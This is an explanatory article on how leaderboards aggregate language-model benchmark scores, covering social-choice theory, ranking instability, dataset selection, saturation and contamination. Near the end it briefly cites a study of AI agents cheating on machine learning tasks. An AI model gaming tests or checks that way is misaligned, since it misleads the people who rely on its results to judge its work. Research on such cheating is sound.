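The last row of the table is based on a 2023 method by Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, which averages over all the complete rankings compatible with the known scores before applying a Borda count. Maverick could be anywhere from first to last in summarisation, so it gets 5 points, the average of 0 to 10. It actually earned 8, and losing three points drops it from second place to fifth. This treatment is neutral when nothing else is known, but it pulls good models down and weak models up. Statistical models that estimate an underlying ability for each language model can take into account that Maverick did well on the other four datasets, but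 they assume that ability on one dataset predicts ability on another.

If only a few scores are missing, the simplest solution is to rank all the models on the datasets they share. For the incomplete table, that means dropping summarisation for every model. The order by plain mean then doesn't change, but Palmyra is second and Maverick fourth by mean win rate. If many scores are missing, the models may share hardly any datasets, and running the missing tests is usually better than estimating their results with a formula.

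## Can any combining rule avoid contradictions?

No rule that uses only ranks avoids contradictions on every possible set of results. It may produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or it may reverse the order of two models when a third is added. Averaging scores avoids both problems but assumes that a point on one dataset is worth as much as a point on any other. Real results are often consistent enough for a rank-based rule to work, at least for identifying the best model.

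### Arrow's theorem

We can treat datasets as voters and models as candidates, so two centuries of research on elections apply to leaderboards. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the basic problem in 1785. Suppose three models rank A, B, C from best to worst on one dataset, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three datasets, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever model we call the best, another model beats it on most of the datasets.

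According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting methods one at a time. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all. In 1950 he proved that none does. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem for benchmarks. With three or more models, no rule that turns the datasets' rankings into an overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

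- Universality: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the result always runs from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never contains a cycle.
- Unanimity: if every dataset puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No dictator: there is no single dataset whose order the overall ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each dataset orders A and B, and not on any other model.

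Each condition is easy to meet if we give up another.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| List the models alphabetically | Unanimity |
| Copy the ranking on one dataset | No dictator |
| Put A above B if most datasets do (pairwise majority) | Ordering |
| Mean win rate, Borda count or Kemeny consensus | Independence |

The main step of the proof uses Condorcet's three rankings again. Call a group of datasets decisive if the overall ranking has to put one model above another whenever the whole group does. By unanimity, all the datasets together are decisive. Now split any decisive group into two parts, X and Y, and suppose the results are as follows:

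| Datasets | Ranking |
|---|---|
| X | A, B, C |
| Y | C, A, B |
| All others | B, C, A |

X and Y both put A above B, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking puts C below A, it agrees with X against every other dataset, because only X puts A above C. If it puts C level with A or higher, then C is also above B, and the ranking agrees with Y against every other dataset, because only Y puts C above B. By independence, no other model can change this result, and a further step extends it from one pair of models to all pairs. So either X or Y is decisive alone. We can keep splitting the decisive group until it is a single dataset, which is then a dictator.

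### Why averages are exempt

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use ranks, because he allowed no other input. He thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of preference to another's, since nobody can say how much more strongly one person must feel to outweigh another who disagrees.

A plain mean makes this kind of trade, since a large lead on one task can outweigh small deficits on others. In HELM Long Context, Gemini 2.0 Flash leads Llama 4 Maverick by 0.07 on SQuAD and trails by 0.02 on multiple choice and 0.01 on summarisation, so it has the higher mean. Each model's mean depends only on its own scores, so adding another model can't reverse their order. The ranking can't contain a cycle either, because each model gets a single number.

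Whether the trade is fair depends on the datasets. If both use accuracy, a point at least means one more correct answer in a hundred, though Zhang and Hardt note that a point may be much easier to gain on one dataset than on another. It is harder to justify treating a point of accuracy as equal to a point of ROUGE-L. Standardising the scores first doesn't solve this, because adding a model can then reverse the order of two others again.

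### How a new model can reverse two others

Zhang and Hardt illustrate the failure of independence with nine tasks and three models, which a fourth then joins:

| Tasks | Three models | With D added |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5–7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8–9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A beats B on six tasks and C on four, for ten wins. B also has ten wins, three against A and seven against C. C has seven, five against A and two against B. Zhang and Hardt divide these totals by 27, nine tasks times three models, because they count each model among its own opponents. The win rates are therefore 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27, with A and B tied for first.

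Then D arrives. A beats it on six tasks, B on all nine and C on two. The new win rates are 16/36 for A, 19/36 for B, 9/36 for C and 10/36 for D. B is now ahead of A, although the order of A and B is the same as before on every task. (The paper prints 17/36 for A, but nine tasks with six pairs each give 54 wins, and the other three models account for 38 of them. The order is the same either way.)

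D ranks directly below B on every task, as a smaller version of B might. A developer could therefore raise a model's rank under mean win rate by also submitting a slightly weaker version of it. Switching to pairwise majority wouldn't produce a clear winner here, because A beats B by 6 tasks to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

Second place in HELM Long Context also depends on which other models are in the table. Flash and Maverick each beat the other on two datasets and tie on HotPotQA, so only their results against other models can separate them by win rate. Counting ties as half, Maverick has 36 wins out of 50 and Flash has 35. They have the same number of wins against eight of the nine other models, but Maverick beats Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on all five datasets and Flash beats it on only four, because Flash Lite's summaries scored 0.155 against Flash's 0.151. Without Flash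 Lite in the table, Maverick and Flash would each have 31 wins out of 45 and share second place.

### Diversity and stability

To find out how unstable real benchmarks are, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties of each. *Diversity* is the degree to which the tasks rank the models differently:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks and m is the number of models. To get S, we add up each model's ranks over all tasks, subtract the average total from each total, and sum the squared differences. If all tasks give the same ranking, the totals are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. With random rankings, the totals are nearly equal and diversity is close to 1. In the example with nine tasks, the totals for A, B and C are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and diversity is 0.96. For HELM Long Context, diversity is about 0.32.

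*Sensitivity* is the largest change in the overall ranking that somebody could cause without changing the order of the models on any task. For benchmarks that average scores, the change consists of replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones:

new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × chance level

Adding noise to a task's labels leaves a share α of them intact. Lowering α shrinks all the gaps between models on the task by the same factor, so it has the same effect on the overall ranking as lowering the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt used a program to search for the values of α, usually no lower than 0.01, that would disturb the ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the selection of weaker models that would most disturb the order of that top fifth.

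They report detailed results for three benchmarks that average scores. OpenLLM is the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Benchmark | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 of 27 possible places |
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 of 86 |
| OpenLLM | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 of 99 |

Across all the benchmarks that average scores, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. Across the eleven that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark can't be both diverse and stable.

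This is partly true by construction. No choice of weights can change the result if all tasks rank the models the same way, but if their rankings differ, a search that may cut all tasks but one to a hundredth of their weight can bring the overall ranking close to that one task's. Calling such a change irrelevant is also a stretch, since a suite whose summarisation data are 99% noise no longer usefully tests summarisation. OpenLLM's high diversity may also be partly due to the choice of models. The study used only its top 100 out of thousands, and task rankings are more likely to differ when models perform similarly.

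Milder changes are more informative. When every task kept at least 10% of its labels, a model could still move by as much as 18% to 71% of the possible places, depending on the benchmark. When every task kept at least half its labels, the largest move on OpenLLM was still 45%, and 13% of model pairs switched order. Differences in weight this large also occur without added noise. In HELM Long Context, the standard deviation of the scores is five times as large on SQuAD as on summarisation.

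The effect was also large in relative terms for the benchmarks that use win rates. In more than half of them, weaker models could move one of the leaders by at least 50% of the possible places. But seven of the eleven come from a suite for image generators with only 26 models. The top fifth there is about five models, so 50% is two places. Dropping from first to third may matter a lot to a developer, but it is a smaller change than the percentage suggests.

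### When the rankings have structure

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real results may never include the combinations that cause contradictions. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that rule out cycles. They treated metrics, rather than datasets, as the voters. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they ranked language models by accuracy, response time, output length and other measures that HELM recorded.

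The best-known pattern is *single-peakedness*. Rankings are single-peaked if we can line up the models so that each metric has one best model and gets steadily worse as we move away from it in either direction. The results for three OpenAI models on questions about ageing are an example:

| Model | Accuracy | Seconds | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-4 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
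| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Shorter times and outputs count as better. Accuracy is best at the top of the table and falls down the rows, speed is best at the bottom, and length is best in the middle. A different model is best on each metric, but the rankings are still single-peaked.

With three models, rankings are single-peaked if the model in the middle never comes last. This prevents a cycle when the number of metrics is odd. Suppose GPT-4 is in the middle and most metrics rank GPT-4 Turbo above it. Those metrics must rank GPT-3.5 Turbo last, so GPT-4 Turbo beats both other models by majority. The same argument applies if most metrics rank GPT-3.5 Turbo above GPT-4. If neither model beats GPT-4, then GPT-4 beats both. One model therefore always beats the other two, which is impossible in a cycle. In Condorcet's example, each model comes last once, so no line-up makes the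 rankings single-peaked. In *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Morreau (2025) recommends checking this as an exercise.

Single-peaked rankings don't guarantee a sensible result, however. In the table, the majority order is GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is the most accurate model but comes last because it ranks below both others on time and length, even though the differences in length are a few hundredths of a byte.

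Gordienko and colleagues found majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 Turbo beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 Turbo on time and length. When they ranked models by average rank, adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of at least one pair in 44 subjects. In world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

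However, when they tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics (3,486 settings in all), the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 settings (41%). Across all settings and subjects, pairwise majority gave a ranking without contradictions 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings.

The difference comes from how they searched. A subject counted among the 51 if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics. With 22 models, there are about 30,000 such combinations per subject, so even rare cycles would turn up. The 3,486 settings were mostly sets of three to five models. Larger sets did worse. With three metrics and nine models, which is fewer models than leaderboards usually have, pairwise majority was free of contradictions 80% of the time, and the rankings were single-peaked only 23% of the time.

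The choice of metrics mattered even more. Four of the six metrics in this part of the study were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they treat answer format. Among settings that used only these four, 99% were single-peaked on all subjects, as expected from such similar metrics, compared with 33% of settings that included time or length. The overall figure of 41% also depends on breaking ties alphabetically, and falls to 30% with random tie-breaking.

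Single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary to prevent cycles. Gordienko and colleagues also examined seven older machine learning programs on 80 datasets, ranking them by accuracy, training time and test time. None of the 80 sets of rankings was single-peaked. Even so, 40 of them gave a complete majority ranking, and in 61 one program beat each of the others by majority.

### Consequences for a mixed suite

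In a mixed suite, the datasets act as voters, and unlike datasets give less reason to expect single-peaked rankings of the models. HELM Long Context already contains a counterexample. Among GPT-4.1 mini, Flash and Palmyra X5, Palmyra comes last on SQuAD, Flash on HotPotQA and GPT-4.1 mini on multiple choice, so no ordering of the three models makes the rankings single-peaked. Flash beats GPT-4.1 mini on three of the five datasets, and GPT-4.1 mini beats Palmyra on three of the five, but Palmyra ties with Flash. One more correct multiple-choice answer from Palmyra would have put it ahead of Flash and completed a cycle.

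When the majority results don't form a complete ranking, *Beyond Arrow* recommends looking for a model that beats every other. If there isn't one, it recommends finding the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it and treating that group as a shortlist.

In HELM Long Context, GPT-4.1 beats each rival on at least four of the five datasets. If we set it aside and repeat the procedure, the smallest such group is Flash, Maverick, Palmyra and mini. The other six models follow in a consistent order. Each of the four also comes second under at least one of the usual combining rules, so it would be better for a leaderboard to list them as joint second than to pick an order.

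A clear winner may be fairly common. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026), a separate study that treats datasets as voters, reports one among 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and another among 4,507 models on 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Both collections are more uniform than a suite that mixes summaries with exam questions, so this is only weak evidence about mixed suites.

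The same study gives a reason to keep mean win rate despite its dependence on third models. The team calculated how many datasets a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to first place, assuming that the model would then get a perfect score on each of them. These are the medians over all models:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16 | 13 |
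| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate was the hardest to cheat in this way. But the calculation keeps the list of competitors fixed, so it doesn't account for developers who also submit a weaker related model. A leaderboard that uses win rates could guard against that by limiting how many models a developer may enter, or by calculating the rates against a fixed set of reference models.

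Even a ranking without contradictions can neglect part of a suite. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Pairwise majority gives the order a to f with no cycle, and the top three are the three models that the 40% like least. HELM Long Context could have the same problem, because three of its five datasets involve answering questions. If those three agreed completely, pairwise majority would produce their order and the summarisation and retrieval scores would have no effect. Combining the question-answering datasets into a single vote first would prevent this.

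## How far does the choice of datasets decide the winner?

The choice of datasets often decides the winner when the leading models are close, but rarely when one model is well ahead. The best-known evidence for the first case is *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), which ranked 55 models by their average scores on every possible selection of the eight SuperGLUE datasets. The 70 possible selections of four datasets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orders of the top three. The top five varied about as much.

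### Close models are easy to reorder

The 55 models were much more alike than the models on an ordinary leaderboard. They came from *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), a Google study of the Transformer, the neural network design behind almost all language models. The team wanted to know which of the many proposed changes to this design helped. They started from a standard Transformer with 223 million parameters and made variants of it, for example with more layers or a different function inside each layer. They trained most of them on the same text for the same number of steps, then fine-tuned them on SuperGLUE. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement.

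The five best variants in Narang and colleagues' study averaged 76.77, 76.45, 76.17, 76.00 and 75.96 on SuperGLUE, and the tenth averaged 75.24. With gaps this small, leaving out a few datasets can easily change the order. The gaps may not be real, since they measured variation between training runs only early in training, and not for SuperGLUE scores. When they repeated the study with a different way of encoding word positions, the leader fell from 76.77 to 70.70, and a variant that had scored 73.32 took first place with 76.84. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the comparison with newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters, and again most of the changes didn't help.

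Counting different orders also makes the ranking look more unstable than it is, because a swap between second and third place counts as a new order. If ten models were tied and chance picked the top three, 70 independent draws would give about 67 different orders. The number of winners is easier to interpret. Ten tied models would almost certainly all win at least once in 70 draws, but in fact only six models won.

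Weaker models had little chance with any selection. Dehghani and colleagues looked more closely at ten of the variants. These are four of the selections they list:

| SuperGLUE datasets used | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Switch Transformer | Mixture of experts | Adaptive softmax |
| BoolQ and CB | Adaptive softmax | Standard Transformer | Mixture of experts |
| WiC only | Mixture of experts | Switch Transformer | Standard Transformer |
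| WSC only | Universal Transformer | Switch Transformer | Adaptive softmax |

Each selection has a different winner, but three of the ten variants did not reach the top five in any selection listed. Their SuperGLUE averages were at least seven points below the fifth-place variant's. Across all 55 models, the ranking on a single dataset had an average Kendall's tau of 0.648 with the full ranking, so about 82% of pairs of models were in the same order in both.

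### Removing a dataset from HELM Long Context

First place in HELM Long Context depends much less on the choice of datasets. The table gives each model's total score and its rank among all 11 models.

| Model | All five datasets | Without HotPotQA | Without SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.938 (1st) | 2.238 (1st) | 2.058 (1st) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.648 (2nd) | 2.008 (5th) | 1.828 (3rd) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.637 (3rd) | 2.087 (2nd) | 1.787 (6th) |
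| Palmyra X5 | 2.622 (4th) | 2.052 (3rd) | 1.842 (2nd) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.596 (5th) | 2.046 (4th) | 1.816 (4th) |
| Nova Premier | 2.498 (6th) | 1.928 (7th) | 1.788 (5th) |

GPT-4.1 mini ranks second because of its large lead on HotPotQA, and without that dataset it ranks fifth. Flash ranks third, but removing SQuAD drops it to sixth, 0.001 behind Nova Premier. Removing any one of the other three datasets leaves both ranks unchanged.

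GPT-4.1 wins on 28 of the 31 possible selections of one or more of the five datasets. It loses to Llama 4 Scout on summarisation alone, and to Palmyra on retrieval alone and on retrieval combined with summarisation. Second place depends far more on the selection. Among the ten ways to choose three datasets, mini comes second four times, Flash three times, Palmyra twice and Nova Premier once.

If one model scores at least as high as another on every dataset, no selection of datasets will put it behind. This is true of 25 of the 55 pairs of models in HELM Long Context, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. For each of the other 30 pairs, choosing the right datasets can put either model ahead.

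These models ranked similarly on HELM Capabilities, which uses a completely different set of datasets. Stanford CRFM reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between the two rankings, and GPT-4.1 was also first on HELM Capabilities by then. So the choice of datasets probably has little effect on which of these models look strong or weak, but a large effect on the order of the four or five behind the leader.

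### Several datasets for one skill

A suite with several near-duplicate datasets counts the same skill several times. Suppose HELM Long Context had a second multiple-choice dataset on which every model scored the same as on the first. Flash would then rank second and mini fifth, even though the added dataset would provide no new information about either model.

Real suites contain a lot of overlap. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) used principal component analysis to find how many weighted sums of scores are needed to capture 90% of the variation between models.

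| Collection | Models | Datasets or subjects | Sums needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 | 57 | 2 |
| MTEB | 263 | 56 | 6 |
| Nine leaderboards merged | 118 | 114 | 8 |

MMLU has the most overlap, as expected from 57 sets of multiple-choice exam questions, but even in the merged leaderboards, eight sums are enough to summarize 114 benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a related test in which researchers hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was below 15% for 35 of 49 benchmarks.

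Despite these results, most datasets may still be useful for choosing between leading models. An error of 15% on a score of 80 is 12 points, far more than the usual gap at the top of a leaderboard. Much of the overlap also comes from weak models, which do badly on everything. The last 10% of the variation may include most of the difference between two strong models.

Overlap can also favour one kind of model. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of GLUE's datasets require comparing two texts. This suits Transformers because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. The team suggests researchers might have put more work into other designs if GLUE had contained different, equally sensible tasks.

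### What happens to be available

Suites depend on existing public data, much of which is in English and has short answers. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) classified 44 of 60 text benchmarks as English-only and 28 as having a closed format, such as multiple choice, in the EvalEval Coalition's study *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They had added multilingual and open-ended benchmarks to fill gaps in their sample, so both shares are probably higher among the benchmarks that developers usually report.

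HELM Long Context has the same bias towards English. Its multiple-choice and summarisation data come from ∞Bench, which has 12 tasks in English and Chinese, and Stanford CRFM chose two English ones. Stanford CRFM also chose two of the 13 tasks in RULER, its other source of questions, and both are question answering. It acknowledges that the leaderboard includes no images, realistic conversations or use of tools. A model gets no credit here for reading long Chinese documents well or for writing well, although writing was the largest category of requests from OpenAI's customers in the InstructGPT study.

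### When datasets stop separating models

When a suite's score is a plain mean, a saturated dataset, on which the leading models all score near the maximum, has almost no effect on their order. The other datasets decide it. A suite can therefore come to measure something narrower even if nobody changes it. If models reach the ceiling on reading and summarisation but not on mathematics, their ranking on a general suite gradually comes to depend mainly on mathematics.

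Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected error in that gap:

error = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

saturation index = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / error)² )

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, as fractions, and *n* is the number of questions. The index approaches 1 when the top five are too close to separate and 0 when they are far apart. It is 0.7 or more for the 29 benchmarks that the team considers highly saturated, and at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

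But the count of 29 depends heavily on the formula. The usual estimate of the error divides by *n*, the number of questions, while this one divides by the square root of *n* because the team didn't want a few huge datasets to dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% on a dataset of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%, the index is 0.89, close to the highest category. With the usual error it would be 0.03. When the team switched to the usual error as a check, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a Spearman correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. So the index is better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

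The index also can't distinguish a solved dataset from one on which the top five models all score 20%. Akhtar and colleagues call the second case stagnation, and while it lasts, it affects a ranking in the same way as a solved dataset.

Choosing newer datasets does not reliably avoid saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that discusses the same study, gives saturation rates of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. The difference was not statistically significant.

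### Picking favourable datasets

The author of a new method can also choose the datasets on which it does well. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this outside language processing by presenting a worthless way of comparing time series as if it were a real discovery. The worthless method beat the standard one on all 20 datasets reported, because those 20 were picked from a larger archive.

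*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared logistic regression with gradient boosting on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting did better on average, but reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression led to the opposite conclusion.

Choosing among as few as twelve datasets can decide the winner. Suppose a new method and an existing one are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. If an author fixes five datasets in advance, the new method has a 3% chance of winning on all five. If the author tries twelve and reports the new method's best five, that chance rises to 81%.

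Developers of language models have a lot of freedom to choose which datasets they report scores on. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They found scores on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, for 61 of the models, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, for 56. A developer may have left out a score to hide a bad result or simply because it had no interest in the test, and readers usually can't tell which. With a fixed suite, the suite's makers choose the datasets instead of the developers.

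### Choosing a representative subset

Running a full suite is expensive, so some researchers look for a few datasets that give nearly the same ranking. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tried this on three collections, one of which contained 57 MTEB datasets with scores for 31 embedding models. Their method doesn't need any scores to make the selection:

1. They wrote a short description of each dataset in a fixed format, covering its task, subject, language and length of text.
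2. BERT turned each description into an embedding.
3. A program chose a few datasets. One version, farthest-first, repeatedly added the dataset least like those already chosen. Another, k-means, sorted the datasets into groups and took the most typical one from each.
4. They ranked the models by their average rank on the chosen datasets and compared this with the ranking on all 57.

The paper reports totals over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, which convert to these averages:

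| Selection method | Spearman correlation with full ranking | Average error in rank | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.93 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| Farthest-first (cosine distance) | 0.96 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| K-means | 0.94 | 1.2 | 0.69 |

Random subsets already did well, so careful selection could improve little on them. The last column, mean reciprocal rank, matters more for identifying the winner. This measure normally gives 1 point if the right answer comes first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on. The right answer here is presumably the winner on the full suite. Farthest-first preserved the whole order best but was much worse than random choice at keeping the winner near the top.

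To reach a correlation of 0.90, a typical method needed five or six MTEB datasets on average, but twelve under a stricter criterion that allows for unlucky samples. The approach also worked for time series, but it was no better than random choice at preserving the ranking of recommender systems, which suggest products or films. The team described the recommender datasets mostly by size and user activity, which are apparently poor predictors of which system will do well.

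Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BENTO*, measured the similarity of datasets by asking whether examples from one help a model with another. They put solved examples from one MMLU subject into the prompt, asked Llama 2 13B questions from a second subject and recorded its accuracy. They did this for every pair of subjects and treated two subjects as similar if their examples had similar effects on accuracy across all the subjects. They then looked for the subset that maximises this sum:

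coverage = sum over all subjects of (similarity to the closest chosen subject)

A second history subject adds little to a subset that already includes one. For 14 models, average accuracy on a subset of only three of the 57 subjects differed from full MMLU accuracy by at most 3.8 points, and usually by less than 2. These differences changed the order of at most two of the 91 pairs of models. When GPT-4 picked three subjects by name, the difference was as large as 9 points. The close match with the first subset is a strong result, but MMLU is an easy case because all its subjects use the same format and metric.

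### Rating the datasets themselves

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, rate each benchmark instead of looking for a subset. They tested 11 models on 15 benchmarks for mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, and calculated three measures:

- Ranking consistency is the average Kendall's tau between a benchmark's ranking and those of other benchmarks in the same field.
- Discriminability is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, multiplied by the square root of the share of model pairs that differ by more than two points.
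- Capability alignment starts at 1 and falls whenever a smaller model answers a question correctly that a larger model from the same family gets wrong.

AIME 2024 had the best combined score (0.79), and SIQA, a dataset about social situations, had the worst (0.40). ARC, a set of science questions, agreed well with other benchmarks (0.79) but barely separated the models (0.11).

Each measure can reward the wrong thing. Testing a neglected skill may be the best reason to include a dataset, but such a dataset's results will often differ from the others', which lowers its consistency. Dividing by the mean favours very hard datasets, such as AIME. AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points and any difference between models passes the two-point threshold. The third measure assumes that larger models should do better, so using it to select questions makes a test more likely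 to confirm that they do.

Qian and colleagues also used their measures to keep only 35% of the questions. The shortened benchmarks ranked the models almost as the full ones did, with a tau of 0.93. Three models that weren't used to select the questions moved one place on average.

The Benchmark Health Index covers 158 benchmarks and rates each on three measures with nearly equal weights. *Discrimination* is how widely models' scores spread. *Anti-saturation* is how much room for improvement remains, giving more weight to the scores of strong models. *Impact* is how many models have a reported score, again giving strong models more weight.

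| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1st |
| ZeroBench | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 7th |
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 16th |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 57th |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 140th |

GSM8K's low rank is reasonable, since leading models solve nearly all of it. AIME 2025's rank is less convincing. It had almost no room for improvement left, but ranked as high as 16th partly because so many developers reported it. Popularity makes comparison easier, because more models have a score, but it doesn't make a test better. A team that chose datasets by this index would partly be copying other teams' choices.

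Neither study's measures show whether a benchmark tests what its makers say it tests. A dataset with many wrong reference answers could still be popular and produce widely spread model scores.

### Will the same subset work for future models?

A subset chosen to match today's ranking relies on patterns in today's scores. Past models that were good at chemistry were usually good at physics too, so one subject could stand in for the other. If developers train a new model heavily on chemistry, its chemistry score may no longer predict its physics score.

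HELM Long Context shows that a subset of datasets can nearly reproduce the full suite's ranking and still miss a difference that would change the winner. If the summarisation and retrieval datasets are dropped, leaving SQuAD, HotPotQA and the multiple-choice dataset, just one of the 55 pairs of models changes order and one becomes a tie. But a new model that matched GPT-4.1 mini on everything except retrieval, where it scored 0.60, would be first on the full suite and tied for second on the subset.

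Most tests of dataset subsets use models similar to those used to choose the subset. *SimBA* (2025) chose datasets using 80% of the models and predicted the scores of the remaining 20%. Adding datasets generally reduced the error, but by less and less. Smola used a harder test, with models released after the selection. Maximising coverage, nearly the same method as in BENTO, remained among the best of seven selection methods. This is encouraging, but its error could still be large.

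Once a small subset becomes the official test, developers have a reason to concentrate on it, and five datasets are easier to target than 57. This problem won't show up in data on past models, so a team that uses a subset should occasionally run the full suite on some new models and check that the two rankings still agree.

### Weights for a particular purpose

Instead of looking for a set of datasets that represents everyone's needs, a suite could let users decide what counts. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue that no single ranking suits everybody who uses language models. They want leaderboards to report the figures that matter in practice, including properties such as efficiency and fairness, so that users can rank the models by their own needs. Applied to a mixed suite, this means that each user sets the weights:

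score for a user = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_D s_D, where the weights add up to 1

A company that mainly needs to find passages in long conversations might give retrieval 70% of the weight in HELM Long Context and divide the rest equally among the other four datasets. Palmyra would then come first, just ahead of GPT-4.1. If retrieval gets less than 68%, GPT-4.1 stays first. Llama 4 Scout wins only when summarisation gets at least about 99% of the weight. Most users would therefore choose GPT-4.1, and only those with very specialised needs would benefit from setting their own weights. The choice among the next four models depends much more on the weights.

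When users choose their own dataset weights, they no longer share a common ranking. Two research teams with different weights can't easily tell whose model is better, and nobody can follow progress over several years if the weights keep changing. A developer could also look for weights that put its own model first and present them as a typical customer's needs. A leaderboard can avoid most of these problems by publishing one fixed default ranking along with every dataset score, so users can still calculate their own rankings.

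Reweighting scores can't make up for missing datasets. A company that writes letters in German will learn little from HELM Long Context no matter how it weights the five scores, and would do better to collect a hundred of its own letters and test the models on those.

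## Why do datasets disagree about which model is better?

Datasets disagree about which model is better partly because models have different strengths and some have had more training for a particular kind of test. In an experiment with 61 small open models, about half of the disagreement disappeared when every model received the same training before each test. Chance also plays a part when models perform similarly.

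It's impossible to tell from scores alone whether a model is better at a skill or has just had more practice with a dataset's style of question. Suppose model A does better on school mathematics and model B on reading. If A is better at mathematics, someone with mathematical questions should choose it. If A has only seen more questions in that dataset's style, B may catch up after a little training, or do just as well on mathematics questions in another style.

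### Test items in the training data

The most direct form of practice is contamination, when test items end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where public datasets are posted. SQuAD's questions, for example, have been public since 2016.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents cheat on machine learning tasks, lists several ways a test can influence training. Test items may enter the training data directly, in paraphrase, or through another dataset derived from the test. A developer can also test many versions of a model on the same dataset and keep the best one, which adapts the model to the test even though no text leaks.

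Contamination is easiest to detect for someone who has the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check from October 2026. Its team compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, and looked for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Searching for identical text alone would miss a pair like this invented one:

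- "A shop sells pens in boxes of 12. Mia buys 4 boxes and loses 5 pens. How many does she have?"
- "Four crates hold a dozen apples each. After Tom eats five, how many remain?"

Both questions have the answer 4 × 12 − 5 = 43, but they share hardly any wording. People could also disagree about whether the second question is a copy of the first or just another problem of the same type.

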